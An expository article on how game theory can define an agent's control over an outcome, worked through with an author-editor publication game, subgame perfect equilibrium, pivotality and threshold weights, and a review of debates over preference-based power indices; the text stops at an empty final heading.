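# Formal definitions of control in game theory: how far an agent's preferences determine an outcome

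## Sequential games, preferences and equilibrium

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the result depends on the choices of several agents, and each agent must consider what the others will do. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave it its first general formulation in 1944, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*. The theory can make precise the idea of an agent's control over an outcome. On a natural reading, an author controls whether an article appears to the extent that the result would be different if the author wanted something different. Game theorists have no standard definition of control in this sense, and most of the relevant literature uses the terms power, influence or freedom. Any such definition needs a description of the rules, a description of what people want, and a way to predict what they will do given both.

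### Rules and wants

Asking what would have happened if someone had wanted something else means changing that person's preferences while holding everything else fixed. The usual definition of a game makes this awkward because it includes the players' payoffs. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, needed to separate payoffs from the rest of the game for a theorem about strategic voting, and introduced the term game form for "a game without utilities attached to outcomes". For example, a voting rule specifies who may vote and how ballots determine a winner, and it stays the same whatever the voters think of the candidates. Miller (2007), in *Power in Game Forms*, therefore considers game forms the appropriate way to represent constitutions, electoral systems and power relationships generally.

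In a sequential game, also called an extensive game, the players move in turn. *Dynamics and Coalitions in Sequential Games* (Brihaye, Geeraerts and colleagues, 2017) defines such a game by its players, their actions, the sequences of actions that can occur, whose turn it is after each unfinished sequence, the possible outcomes, the outcome of each finished sequence, and each player's preference relation over the outcomes. The game without the preference relations is called the game form. It can be drawn as a tree in which play starts at the root, each branching point belongs to one player, each branch is an action, and each leaf has an outcome. The game has perfect information if every player, when moving, knows all the moves made so far.

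In an example from Brihaye and colleagues, Player 1 can end the game with outcome x or pass the move to Player 2, who picks y or z. Player 1 likes z best, then x, then y. If Player 2 likes y best, then z, then x, Player 1 foresees that passing would lead to y and so settles for x. If Player 2 instead prefers z to y, and nothing else changes, Player 1 passes and the outcome is z. The outcome therefore depends on Player 2's preferences, even though in the first case she never moves and gets the outcome she likes least.

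Game theorists usually represent an agent's preferences with a utility function, which gives higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers. The utility is ordinal if only the order of the numbers matters, and cardinal if the sizes of the gaps matter too. Game theorists need cardinal utility once chance or uncertainty comes in. Neither kind implies selfishness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that a player's utility function is supposed to cover everything the player cares about, so if an editor accepts a paper out of kindness to its author, her utility for accepting it already includes that kindness. Many economists go further and treat utility as a summary of how an agent consistently chooses, without claiming anything about the agent's mind. On that view, imagining someone with different preferences means imagining someone disposed to choose differently.

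### The publication game

An author must decide whether to submit an article to a journal. Submitting takes time and trouble, which lowers his utility by *c* = 0.2 whatever the outcome. If he submits, an editor accepts or rejects the article. Publication is worth *a* to the author and *e* to the editor, and either value may be negative. Non-publication is worth 0 to both. Each knows both *a* and *e* (if these values were private, the game would be Bayesian).

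The game can end in three ways. If the author doesn't submit the article, both players get 0. If he submits and the editor rejects it, he gets −0.2 and she gets 0. If he submits and she accepts, he gets *a* − 0.2 and she gets *e*. The first two endings count as the same outcome, non-publication, although the author prefers the first. The 0.2 is also part of his preferences, since it measures how much he dislikes submitting, but it stays fixed and only *a* and *e* vary.

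The tree has the same shape as the entry game in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information* (Osborne, 2004), where a challenger decides whether to enter a market and, if it enters, an incumbent acquiesces or fights.

A strategy is a complete plan that names an action for every point at which the player might have to move, including points that play never reaches. The editor's strategy is "accept if he submits" or "reject if he submits", and she has one even when nothing arrives. "Plan" is an odd word for this, as Osborne admits for games in which a player's own earlier choice rules out one of her later moves. For such moves, Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Extensive Games and Subgame Perfect Equilibrium*, suggest reading the unused parts of a strategy as what the other players believe she would do. That reading also suits the editor, because when the author does not submit, her strategy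 matters only as his expectation of what she would do.

Solving the game starts with the last move, which is the editor's. She accepts a submission if *e* is above 0 and rejects it if *e* is below 0. The author can anticipate this. If *e* is below 0, submitting would bring him −0.2 and keeping the article brings him 0, so he keeps it, however large *a* is. If *e* is above 0, submitting brings him *a* − 0.2, so he submits if *a* is above 0.2.

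| Author | Editor | Editor's response to a submission | Author's move | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* > 0.2 | *e* > 0 | Accept | Submit | Published |
| *a* > 0.2 | *e* < 0 | Reject | Keep | Not published |
| *a* < 0.2 | *e* > 0 | Accept | Keep | Not published |
| *a* < 0.2 | *e* < 0 | Reject | Keep | Not published |

No author in this table ever receives a rejection. In three of the four cases the author submits nothing, so an onlooker could not tell an author put off by a hostile editor from one who didn't much care about publication. An author with *a* = 0.1 does want publication, but not enough to make submitting worthwhile.

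### Backward induction and subgame perfect equilibrium

Reasoning from the end of the tree to its root is called backward induction. Apt and Simon (2022), in *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information*, write it as an algorithm:

1. Find a decision point from which every branch leads straight to an ending.
2. Select the ending that is best for the player who moves there. If several are equally good for that player, take any of them.
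3. Replace the decision point with the selected ending.
4. Repeat until only the root is left.

In *Acyclicity of Preferences, Nash Equilibria, and Subgame Perfect Equilibria*, Le Roux (2007) traces the study of sequential games to Ernst Zermelo's 1912 result that in chess either White can force a win, Black can force a win, or both can force a draw. In 1953 Harold Kuhn used backward induction to prove that every finite game of this kind has a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player could do better by changing only their own.

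For sequential games, however, Nash equilibrium is too permissive. Take *a* = 1 and *e* = 1, so that both parties want publication. Suppose the editor's strategy is to reject any submission and the author doesn't submit. He can't gain by submitting, since he would lose 0.2 and still be rejected. She can't gain by changing her strategy either, because she gets 0 whenever no article arrives. This is a Nash equilibrium, but an absurd one, because it rests on a threat that the editor would have no reason to carry out if he did submit.

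Reinhard Selten introduced a stricter concept in 1965 to exclude such cases. He first called it perfect equilibrium, then renamed it subgame perfect equilibrium in Selten (1975), *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*. A subgame is everything that can follow from a given decision point. A set of strategies is a subgame perfect equilibrium if it is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. The publication game has two subgames, the whole game and the editor's decision alone. When *e* = 1, "reject" is not the editor's best choice in the smaller subgame, so the absurd equilibrium is not subgame perfect. Apt and Simon prove that the possible runs of their algorithm produce exactly the subgame perfect equilibria of a finite game with perfect information.

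There are doubts about how well backward induction predicts play in long games. In the centipede game, two players take turns to stop or continue, and continuing tends to increase their combined payoff. In a six-step version that Apt and Simon discuss, backward induction has the first player stop immediately, for payoffs of 1 and 0, although the players would get 6 and 5 if both continued to the end. The reasoning is also peculiar because it requires a player to predict rational behaviour from an opponent who could only have reached that point in the game by behaving irrationally. Robert Aumann showed that, in games without ties, common knowledge that everyone is rational leads to the backward induction result. (Common knowledge means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.) Real people may not have this common knowledge, and Apt and Simon note that in experiments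 with the ultimatum game, a simple two-step bargaining game, people often don't play an equilibrium.

The publication game requires much less of its players. The editor moves last, so she does not need to predict what anyone else will do. The author needs only to be confident that the editor will do what she prefers. If an author submitted when he should not have, the editor might wonder why, but her best reply would be the same.

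### The outcome function

The four cases boil down to a rule that takes the pair (*a*, *e*) and returns an outcome:

*f*(*a*, *e*) = published if *a* > 0.2 and *e* > 0, and not published otherwise.

A preference profile lists every player's preferences, and an outcome function assigns to each profile the outcome that the players reach in equilibrium. To find out what would have happened if a player had wanted something else, one changes that player's entry in the profile and applies the function.

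But the function depends on the solution concept as well as the game form. Under Nash equilibrium, the top row of the table has two possible outcomes, publication and the absurd stand-off, while the other three rows still have only non-publication. If an analyst used Nash equilibrium and always picked the stand-off, then under the same rules the function would never return "published", and neither the author's preferences nor the editor's would affect the outcome.

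Subgame perfection removes that ambiguity, but another remains when payoffs tie. Let *a* = 1 and *e* = 0, so that the editor is indifferent between accepting and rejecting. The author submits and the article appears if he expects her to accept, but he does not submit if he expects her to reject. Both outcomes occur in subgame perfect equilibria. Osborne gets the same result by raising the incumbent's payoff from fighting until it equals the payoff from acquiescing, so backward induction no longer determines whether the challenger should enter.

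The way ties are broken can change the outcome a lot. In an example from Osborne and Rubinstein, one person proposes a division of two apples and the other accepts or rejects it. If she rejects, neither gets any. If the second person would accept an offer of nothing, the proposer takes both apples. If she would refuse it, which leaves her no worse off, they get one each. The outcome function therefore also needs a tie-breaking rule. The formula above resolves ties against publication, so the editor rejects at *e* = 0 and the author keeps the article at *a* = 0.2. The opposite convention would be just as defensible.

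Ties are at least rare. A game has exactly one subgame perfect equilibrium if no player, when it is their turn to move, is ever indifferent between two endings that could still follow (Apt and Simon). The editor values a rejected article and an unsubmitted one equally, at 0, but this tie does not affect uniqueness because she never has to choose between them. Demichelis, Ritzberger and Swinkels (2002) state in *The Simple Geometry of Perfect Information Games* that a game has a single subgame perfect equilibrium at generic payoffs, meaning all payoffs outside a negligible set of special cases. In the publication game, the special cases lie on two lines in the plane of *a* and *e*. They still matter, because a change in *a* or *e* can switch the outcome only by crossing one of those lines.

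Implementation theory studies the link between preferences and equilibrium outcomes in reverse. A designer starts with a desired rule from preferences to outcomes and looks for a game form whose equilibria produce it. In *Subgame Perfect Implementation*, Moore and Repullo (1988) found that if there is at least one private good, which one person can consume separately from the rest, designers can usually implement almost any such rule in subgame perfect equilibrium with no more than three stages of play. If so, a designer who can choose the stages freely also has wide latitude over whose preferences count.

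In the publication game, the stages are given, and either party can make sure that the article doesn't appear. The author can keep it, and the editor can reject whatever the author sends. Miller calls this veto power. He also observes that if two separate players can each guarantee some outcome, it must be the same outcome, since otherwise they could bring about two incompatible results at once. Here that outcome is non-publication. Neither party can secure publication alone, so it remains unclear who controls whether the article appears.

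## Control as dependence of the outcome on what an agent wants

An agent controls whether the article is published if, with everyone else's preferences held fixed, the article would appear under some of the preferences the agent might have had but not under others.

Let *p* be the preferences of agent *i*, *q* the preferences of all the other agents, and X an outcome such as publication. Given *q*, agent *i* has control over X, and is pivotal, if X occurs at *f*(*p*, *q*) but not at *f*(*p*′, *q*) for some admissible preferences *p* and *p*′.

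An agent's control does not depend on its actual preferences. An author with *a* = 1 and an author with *a* = −1 have the same control if they face the same editor, because the definition covers everything either might have wanted. The choice of which preferences are admissible can change how much control an agent has. If an analyst considers only authors who are desperate to publish, with *a* always above 0.5, then no admissible change in *a* alters the outcome, and the author has no control even when the editor is friendly. In the publication game, every value of *a* and *e* is admissible.

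The table below applies the definition to the four cases and shows whether each party gets their wish. A party wishes for publication if its value to them is above 0, and against it if the value is below 0.

| Case | Author has control | Editor has control | Author gets his wish | Editor gets her wish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* > 0.2, *e* > 0: published | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *a* > 0.2, *e* < 0: not published | No | Yes | No | Yes |
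| *a* < 0.2, *e* > 0: not published | Yes | No | Only if *a* < 0 | No |
| *a* < 0.2, *e* < 0: not published | No | No | Only if *a* < 0 | Yes |

The total amount of control depends on the players' preferences. When the author and the editor both want publication enough, both have control, because a change in either one's preference would have prevented it. When neither does, neither has control, because the editor would still reject the article if only the author's preference changed, and would have no submission to accept if only the editor's did.

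The definition is weak because it fixes the others' preferences at a single profile. An agent has *unconditional control* over X if the agent has control over X whatever the others want. Neither the author nor the editor has unconditional control in the publication game, since the author loses control when *e* is below 0 and the editor loses it when *a* is below 0.2.

An agent has *complete control* over X if, whatever the others want, X occurs when the agent wants it to and doesn't occur when the agent wants it not to. Neither the author nor the editor has this either. Even with a friendly editor, the author at *a* = 0.1 wants publication and doesn't get it. The editor does better, since if the author is keen, she gets the outcome she wants, whether she is for or against publication. An author who could post the article on his own website at no cost would have complete control over its appearing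 there.

Complete control implies unconditional control, provided that the agent might want X and might also not want it. The converse is false, because an outcome can depend on someone's preferences without satisfying them. In the example from Brihaye and colleagues, Player 2 has control over whether *x* occurs, but she gets *x* when she likes *y* best and *x* least.

### From acts to preferences

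A well-known earlier version of this idea comes from political science. In *The Concept of Power* (1957), Dahl proposed that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do "something that B would not otherwise do". He used power, influence and control interchangeably. If someone on a street corner commands drivers to keep to the right, the command has no effect, because they would all have done so anyway. A policeman has power over drivers if he makes them turn at a junction where most would have gone straight ahead.

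Dahl measured power as *M* = *p*₁ − *p*₂, where *p*₁ is the probability that B does something if A takes some action and *p*₂ is the probability if A doesn't. His example is a student, Jones, who has a 1% chance of reading a book over the holidays. If his professor threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99%, so *M* is 0.98. (The threat works only if Jones believes it. Bosworth (2022), in *Social power and non-cooperative game theory*, traces the credibility of threats and offers to reputations for punishing and paying.) *M* is 0 if the action makes no difference to the probability, and negative if the action lowers it. A father whose requests to mow the lawn reliably send his son off swimming has a kind of power over him, but its effect is the opposite of what the father wants.

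Dahl compared acting with not acting, and he required A's action to come before B's response. The editor in the second row of the table fails that requirement because no submission ever reaches her, so she never acts. Yet the article would have appeared if she had wanted to publish it, so the outcome depends on what she wants.

A definition based on preferences covers this case. In 1975 the political scientist Jack Nagel defined power as a causal relation between an actor's preferences about an outcome and the outcome itself. Braham (2004), in *Essays on Power, Freedom, and Success*, treats Nagel's work as the authoritative analysis of this kind, although he rejects the approach.

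What counts as power under Dahl's definition depends on what "otherwise" means. *A mathematical theory of power* (De Luca, 2024) collects several later versions of the definition. Randall Bartlett's compares what happens with what would have happened if the first actor had not existed or had not acted. Pranab Bardhan's is closer to game theory: A has power over B if A can alter the game, including its preferences, strategies or information, so that B's equilibrium outcome changes. These comparisons can give different results. If the hostile editor in the second row had not existed, the article would still not have appeared, because there would have been nobody to accept it, but it would have appeared if she had existed and liked it.

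Nagel's relation is causal, whereas the definition in terms of *f* compares two equilibria, so interpreting that comparison causally takes some care. The editor's dislike of the article influences the author only because he knows about it. If she secretly changed her mind, he would still keep the article to himself. So in a game where everyone knows everyone's preferences, "if she had wanted something else" has to mean "if she had wanted something else and he had known it".

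To test whether an outcome depends on an agent's preferences, the analyst compares two games that share a game form but differ in those preferences. Nobody in the publication game changes preferences during play. Balzer (1992), in *Game Theory and Power Theory*, counts utilities among the rules of a game, along with the players' alternatives, and infers that anyone who changes them is playing a different game. That is true on his definition of a game, but it has little force as an objection to varying preferences here, because the analyst is already comparing two games.

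Balzer's practical objection is harder to answer. He argues that nobody has a method for determining people's utilities in real life, and that their tastes change. A claim about control requires two sets of utilities for the same person, one of them hypothetical.

### Moving last

The editor moves last and decides whether to publish what the author submits, but she controls publication only if he submits something or would have done so had she been friendlier. If he doesn't care enough to submit, her preferences make no difference to whether the paper is published, while his do as long as she is friendly.

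Schmidtchen and Steunenberg (2011), in *On the Possibility of a Preference-based Power Index*, discuss a game in which it is best to move first. Three legislators vote one after another on whether to raise their own pay, and a majority decides. Each wants the raise but would rather not vote for it, since constituents will disapprove. A legislator gets 2 if the raise passes and she voted against it, 1 if it passes and she voted for it, 0 if it fails and she voted against it, and −1 if it fails and she voted for it. In the only subgame perfect equilibrium, the first legislator votes against the raise and the other two vote for it, so she gets 2 and they get 1 each.

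Going first spares a legislator an embarrassing vote, but none of the three has control over whether the raise passes. If any one of them detested the raise, the other two would still want it enough to vote for it if they had to, and it would pass.

The voting literature also associates control with coming last. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik devised an index of voting power that credits whoever joins last to complete a winning coalition. Riker (1964), in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, supposes that they chose this member because the last one in can control the form or distribution of the winnings. This control comes from being needed, and it concerns the winnings as much as the decision.

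### Luck and success

People often get what they want without having helped to bring it about. The political theorist Brian Barry, whose account of power Lukes and Haglund (2005) quote and criticise in *Power and Luck*, defined luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness as the increase in that probability if you do try. If a bill has a 60% chance of passing without a lobby's efforts and a 70% chance with them, the lobby's luck is 0.6 and its decisiveness is 0.1. For Barry, an actor is more powerful if it is decisive across a wider range of unfavourable preferences among other people. If Mexico's interests tend to coincide with those of the United States more closely than Costa Rica's do, that makes Mexico luckier than Costa Rica but not more powerful.

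The editor in the bottom row of the table is lucky. She doesn't want the article published and it isn't, but it wouldn't have been published even if she had wanted it to be. Braham gives a starker example, a slave whose preferences always follow his master's. The slave always gets what he wants but may be entirely powerless. To test whether he has control, one has to suppose that he wants something his master does not and see whether the outcome changes.

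This is a difficulty for anyone working from records of what people wanted and what happened. Dahl, with James March and David Nasatir, ranked 34 US senators by how strongly the Senate's decisions varied with their recorded votes between 1946 and 1954. Dahl noticed that a senator with no views of his own would top such a ranking if he always guessed correctly how the majority would vote and voted the same way. He called this the problem of the chameleon. The chameleon's votes match the outcome because the Senate influences him. Ranking senators by control would require knowing what the Senate would have done if a senator had wanted something else while the other senators' preferences stayed the same.

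Barry's distinction between luck and power differs slightly from the distinction between having control and lacking it. The hostile editor facing a keen author gets what she wants without trying, which sounds like luck in Barry's sense. Yet the outcome depends on her preferences, because the author anticipates them. Whether she has power therefore depends on whether the test is effort or preference.

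Lukes and Haglund's argument with the political scientist Keith Dowding is largely about a case like this one. Dowding says that capitalists in a competitive democracy are "systematically lucky" because electoral constraints and short time horizons keep any government from moving to a socialist economy, so capitalists get what they want without having to act. He allows that they may also be powerful. Lukes and Haglund reply that capitalists constrain politicians just by going about their normal business, without needing to lobby or intervene deliberately, because a government's electoral prospects depend heavily on how capitalists behave.

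The two sides should ask what would happen if capitalists wanted something different. If policy would change because politicians cater to their wishes, capitalists have control even when they do nothing. If politicians would do the same thing anyway because they fear voters who dislike upheaval, capitalists are just lucky. Dowding's own test is whether capitalists can respond when someone challenges their interests. An actor could pass one of these tests and fail the other.

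Dowding defines an actor's power as the probability of getting what the actor wants by acting, across all possible worlds that differ from the actual one only in everyone else's preferences. This definition varies the preferences of others, while basic control varies the agent's own. Complete control varies both, requiring the outcome to follow the agent's preferences as they change, whatever everyone else prefers.

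### Feedback control

Engineers use the word control in a different sense. A thermostat controls the temperature of a room by measuring it, comparing it with a set value and switching the heating on or off to reduce the difference. Feedback control in general needs a variable, a way to sense it, a reference value, actions that influence the variable, and a rule for choosing among those actions. It works if the variable stays close to the reference value despite disturbances such as an open window.

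Publication may depend on what the editor wants even though she has no such apparatus and makes at most one decision, which she has no chance to correct. Conversely, a thermostat whose dial is stuck at 20 degrees can be an excellent feedback controller, but it has no second setting to compare with the first, so the question of whether the temperature depends on the setting doesn't arise.

The two meanings are closest in complete control. The outcome then follows the agent's wishes whatever the others want, just as the temperature follows the dial in any weather if the dial moves freely and the heating and cooling are strong enough. With basic control, the agent's wishes may affect the outcome only for some preferences of the others, as turning the dial on a weak heater makes a difference on mild days but not in a hard frost.

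Some people go further and think of a mind as a hierarchy of feedback systems, with a person's purposes as the reference values. This may or may not be a good theory of how people pursue what they want, but an outcome function doesn't require it. The function depends only on what each agent would choose at each decision point.

### Does power depend on preferences at all?

*The Impossibility of a Preference-Based Power Index* (Braham and Holler 2005, also a chapter of Braham's essays) is the most direct attack on this approach. It argues against a group of theorists who wanted to use non-cooperative game theory to measure voting power and to include preferences in the measure.

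The dispute is easiest to see in a three-player game in which *a* needs the support of either *b* or *c* to win. Player *a* can make one of them a take-it-or-leave-it offer of almost nothing, and either would accept because refusing would leave them with nothing. Stefan Napel and Mika Widgrén had concluded in earlier work that *b* and *c* were more or less powerless because, although each could turn a winning coalition into a losing one by leaving, neither would ever choose to. Braham and Holler thought this was a mistake about what power is.

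1. Power is a generic ability. A player has it if, under suitable conditions, some action open to the player would bring about an outcome that would not come about without it.
2. Being disinclined to do something is not the same as being unable to do it.
3. Ability concerns what people can do and doesn't normally extend to what they can want.
4. Having an ability is not the same as using it.
5. Therefore a measure of a player's power must leave out that player's own preferences about the outcome.

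For the second premise, they imagine Robinson Crusoe with a laptop on which he can read *Treasure Island* or watch a Wagner opera. He can't stand Wagner, but it would be absurd to infer that he is unable to watch the opera. For the fourth, they point out that salt is soluble even if it never touches water, and that the US Congress has the power to override a presidential veto even if no president ever vetoes anything.

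The third premise answers the objection that Robinson might hate Wagner so much that he could not choose to watch. Braham and Holler reply that watching was then never one of his strategies, so the analyst should delete it from the game form. His psychology would change the game he is playing, but his preferences would still play no part in measuring his power within it. They call their conclusion a "core theorem", though they admit that it isn't formally a theorem, and they leave aside whether *other* players' preferences should count.

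Napel and Widgrén (2005), in *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, replied that Robinson is a bad example because he is alone. Other people respond to what they think someone wants, and this changes what that person can bring about. Their political example is Muammar Gaddafi, then the ruler of Libya. What his oil money could buy depended on what other governments believed he would do with imported engineering parts and chemicals. When he changed his mind, the US administration changed its mind too, and this changed his options.

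Napel and Widgrén had two further objections. First, dispositions come in degrees (some salts are more soluble than others). To measure power, and not just say whether it exists, one must decide how much weight to give to different circumstances, and Napel and Widgrén would give none to those that equilibrium behaviour rules out. Second, Braham and Holler would remove "take the lift" from a claustrophobe's options but keep it for someone who always takes the stairs for exercise. Napel and Widgrén saw little basis for treating the two so differently, since aversion shades gradually into phobia.

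Schmidtchen and Steunenberg objected to the first premise. They saw no reason to think power has one true meaning, and preferred to choose a definition to suit the research question. They also asked why anyone should care what a player is able to do if doing it would never be rational.

 

Braham and Holler are surely right that disliking an option does not remove it, and a measure that lowered people's power whenever they disliked using it would be a poor one. Control as defined in this section avoids this flaw, because an agent's control is the same whatever the agent actually wants. Napel and Widgrén are also right that a player's own preferences can narrow what the player is in a position to do. The hostile editor is able to accept submissions, but she receives none because the author knows she wouldn't accept them.

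Napel and Widgrén agree with the other side that power concerns potential outcomes, not the utility a player attaches to them. They also agree that preferences can be left out where nobody responds to them, as in many general elections.

An outcome can depend on what an agent wants even if the agent could not bring it about. In the example from Brihaye and colleagues, Player 2 has control over whether *x* occurs, even though this is already settled by the time she moves and none of her actions can produce or prevent it. She still needs some choice to make, because otherwise Player 1 would have no reason to take her preferences into account.

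### When nobody is pivotal

Suppose a board of three replaces the editor. The author is keen and submits his article, the members vote in turn, and a majority decides. Voting is no burden to them, and all three want to publish. The article appears, and it would still have appeared if any one member had been against it. So no member has control over publication, although the board as a whole decided it.

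Philosophers call this overdetermination, because there was more than enough support to produce the result. The bottom row of the table is another case, since the author's reluctance and the editor's hostility are each enough to keep the article out.

One remedy is to apply the definition to groups. A group has control over X if some change in its members' preferences, with everyone else's held fixed, would change whether X occurs. The board has control in this sense, and so does any pair of its members, because two members who turned against the article could stop it. A group can therefore have control even when none of its members has it individually.

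When the members disagree, some of them regain individual control. If two are for publication and one is against, each of the two in favour is pivotal. The dissenter is not, but her opposition makes the other two pivotal. In general, a member of this board is pivotal exactly when the other two disagree.

Another remedy is to look for a smaller group that would have been enough. Braham describes a minimal winning coalition as one in which every member is critical, meaning that the coalition would lose if that member left. On the unanimous board, any two members form such a coalition, so each member belongs to two of them. In this sense each member contributed to the decision, while anyone whose vote could never matter is excluded. But a member can contribute in this sense without having control. All three members can truthfully say "it would have been published without me", which is why the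 absence of individual control is a poor excuse for what a group does together.

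## How strongly an agent must care: threshold conditions

Knowing that an author has control over publication doesn't tell anyone how much he has to care before he gets his way.

An agent's weight *w* on an outcome X is the utility the agent attaches to X itself. Let *v*(*z*) be the agent's utility from an ending *z*, leaving X aside. The agent's total utility is then *v*(*z*) + *w* if X occurs at *z*, and *v*(*z*) if it doesn't. In the publication game, *a* and *e* are already weights in this sense. Raising *w* increases the agent's utility from every ending with publication relative to every ending without it, without changing the agent's ranking within either group.

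Weight here always means how much an agent cares. Political scientists sometimes use the word differently. In *Power and International Relations*, David Baldwin uses the weight of an actor's power to mean the probability that it affects someone else's behaviour, so a country with a 90% chance of achieving its aims in trade talks has more weight than one with a 30% chance.

### Forcing and blocking

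With the other agents' preferences fixed at *q*, the forcing threshold is the lowest *w* at which X occurs in equilibrium. The blocking threshold is the level below which *w* must fall for X to stop occurring. In simple games the two thresholds are the same number. The threshold is infinite if no weight is high enough to bring X about. It is minus infinity if X occurs however much the agent dislikes it, as is the case for each legislator in the pay-raise game.

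In the original publication game, the author's threshold is 0.2 if *e* is above 0 and infinite otherwise. The editor's is 0 if *a* is above 0.2 and infinite otherwise. An infinite threshold cannot be met, however strongly the agent cares.

An agent can force X outright if a single weight is high enough to bring X about whatever the others want, and can block X outright if a single weight is low enough to prevent X whatever the others want. Each party's veto in the original game is an ability to block outright.

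### Letting the author revise

Editors are not usually so all-or-nothing. Suppose the author may revise the article by any amount *r* before submitting it. Revising lowers his payoff by *r* and raises the editor's payoff from publication by *r*. If she accepts, he gets *a* − 0.2 − *r* and she gets *e* + *r*. If she rejects, he gets −0.2 − *r* and she gets 0.

The editor accepts if *e* + *r* is at least 0. A friendly editor needs no revision, and a hostile one needs a revision of −*e*. Getting published therefore costs the author 0.2 + max(0, −*e*), and the article appears when

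*a* ≥ 0.2 + max(0, −*e*).

The original game resolved ties against publication, but here the editor has to accept when she is indifferent. If she rejected at *e* + *r* = 0, a keen author would want to make the smallest revision larger than −*e*. No such revision exists, because he could always revise slightly less and still be accepted, so the game would have no equilibrium. The author's own tie could be resolved either way, and the formula assumes he submits.

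At *e* = −0.5, the author's threshold is 0.7, made up of 0.2 for submitting and 0.5 for revising. At *e* = −2, it rises to 2.2. The same inequality gives the editor's threshold. An author with *a* = 1 will accept at most 0.8 of revision, so the editor blocks publication when *e* is below −0.8. If *a* = 0.5, she blocks it when *e* is below −0.3. If *a* is below 0.2, no value of *e* leads to publication.

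Forcing publication is harder than blocking it for both the author and the editor. If *a* is below 0.2, the author keeps the article to himself whatever the editor's preferences. No value of *a* forces publication against every editor, because a more hostile one would always require more revision. But for each particular editor some *a* is high enough, so the author now has unconditional control, which he lacked in the original game. The editor can no longer block publication regardless of the author's preferences, because for every *e* some author is keen enough to win her over. She can block any given author if she dislikes the article enough, but she can't always bring about publication, because she has no way to pass value to a reluctant author as he can to her by revising.

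This gap closes if the editor can bind herself to pay the author a fee on publication. For example, an author with *a* = 0.1 would submit for a fee of 0.1, and an editor with *e* = 0.5 would gladly pay it. With such fees, publication would occur whenever *a* + *e* is at least 0.2, so each party's threshold would be 0.2 minus the other's weight.

The threshold also depends on the default. If a journal published every article unless the author took 0.2 worth of trouble to withdraw it, the author's threshold would be −0.2, and an author who mildly disliked being published would still be published.

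A similar asymmetry appears in international politics between deterring a state and compelling it. In *Inter-nation influence revisited*, Baldwin cites Karl Deutsch's point that deterrence usually aims to stop another state from doing something it probably wouldn't have done anyway, such as launching a nuclear attack. Compelling a state usually means seeking an outcome that was much less likely to begin with. Governments mostly use threats of force to deter and economic sanctions to compel, so threats may have a better reputation than sanctions because their task is easier.

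### When caring more backfires

So far a greater weight on publication has never hurt the author's chances. It can do so if other people respond to it.

Suppose the author can publish his article in either of two journals. Publication in the minor journal gives him a payoff of *w* − 0.2. Publication in the major one counts double but takes more work, and gives him 2*w* − 0.5. Not submitting gives him 0. A rival who knows *w* moves first and can block all publication, perhaps by starting a dispute over the data. Blocking lowers her payoff by 0.4, a minor publication lowers it by 0.1, and a major one lowers it by 1.

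| Author's weight | Journal he would choose | Rival's loss if she lets him | Rival's move | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *w* ≤ 0.2 | Neither | 0 | Allow | Not published |
| 0.2 < *w* ≤ 0.3 | Minor | 0.1 | Allow | Published |
| *w* > 0.3 | Major | 1 | Block | Not published |

The author prefers the major journal when 2*w* − 0.5 exceeds *w* − 0.2, that is, when *w* is above 0.3. The rival then finds it worth giving up 0.4 to stop him. So the article appears only when *w* is above 0.2 and at most 0.3.

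An author with *w* = 1 would be content with the minor journal, which would give him 0.8, and the rival would be willing to let him publish there. But she knows that he would choose the major journal if she let him go ahead, so she blocks him. He would get published if he could commit to the minor journal in advance. He would also get published if the rival had to decide after seeing where he submitted. She would block the major journal and allow the minor one, so he would choose the minor one at every *w* above 0.2.

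Pretending not to care wouldn't help the author, because his rival knows *w*. It might help in a Bayesian game, where she would have to guess *w*. Riker considers a related trick in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*. Someone with negative power, like the father whose requests lead his son to go swimming, can still get his way by asking for the opposite of what he wants.

A preference can also benefit the person who holds it because of how others react. De Luca models four peasants who sell their labour to a landowner at a wage that falls as they offer more of it. If one peasant starts to care about the landowner's interests, he works more and the wage drops, but he earns more than before, presumably because the others respond to the lower wage by working less. If all four start to care about the landowner's interests, they all become poorer.

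### When there is a single threshold

A single threshold exists only if the outcome is monotone in the weight. With the others' preferences fixed at *q*, if X occurs at a weight *w*, it must also occur at every higher weight. The rival example violates this condition at 0.3.

The condition always holds for someone acting alone. Suppose the agent chooses option *s* at weight *w* and option *s*′ at a higher weight *w*′. Let *P*(*s*) be 1 if *s* leads to X and 0 if it doesn't. Each option is best at its own weight, so

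*v*(*s*) + *wP*(*s*) ≥ *v*(*s*′) + *wP*(*s*′)

*v*(*s*′) + *w*′*P*(*s*′) ≥ *v*(*s*) + *w*′*P*(*s*).

Adding these and cancelling gives (*w*′ − *w*)(*P*(*s*′) − *P*(*s*)) ≥ 0. Since *w*′ is higher than *w*, *P*(*s*′) can't be lower than *P*(*s*), so caring more about X never leads the agent to choose a strategy that makes X less likely.

*Monotone Comparative Statics* (Milgrom and Shannon, 1994) gives a general theory of results like this. It derives a necessary and sufficient condition for the solutions of an optimisation problem to move in one direction as a parameter rises. A central part of the theory is single crossing, which means that the advantage of a higher option over a lower one changes sign at most once, from negative to positive, as the parameter rises. Here, the advantage of an option that leads to X over one that doesn't is a constant plus *w*, so it crosses zero exactly once.

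*A Comment on "Monotone Comparative Statics"* (Amir and Rietzke, 2025) shows that much weaker conditions are enough for comparing only two cases, such as the same decision maker under two regimes. Many claims about control make this kind of comparison, for example between an editor as she is and the same editor had she liked the article. A threshold covers the whole range of weights, so comparing two cases is not enough to establish one.

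In a game, the proof still holds as long as the other players' strategies stay the same, because in equilibrium each player's strategy is a best reply to the rest. A higher weight can therefore undo X only if another player changes strategy, as the rival does. In the publication game, with or without revision, nobody has a reason to change strategy in a way that undoes X. The editor's rule for accepting articles doesn't depend on *a*. The author's strategy does depend on *e*, but a friendlier editor makes him more willing to submit.

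### Cheap control and the costs of power

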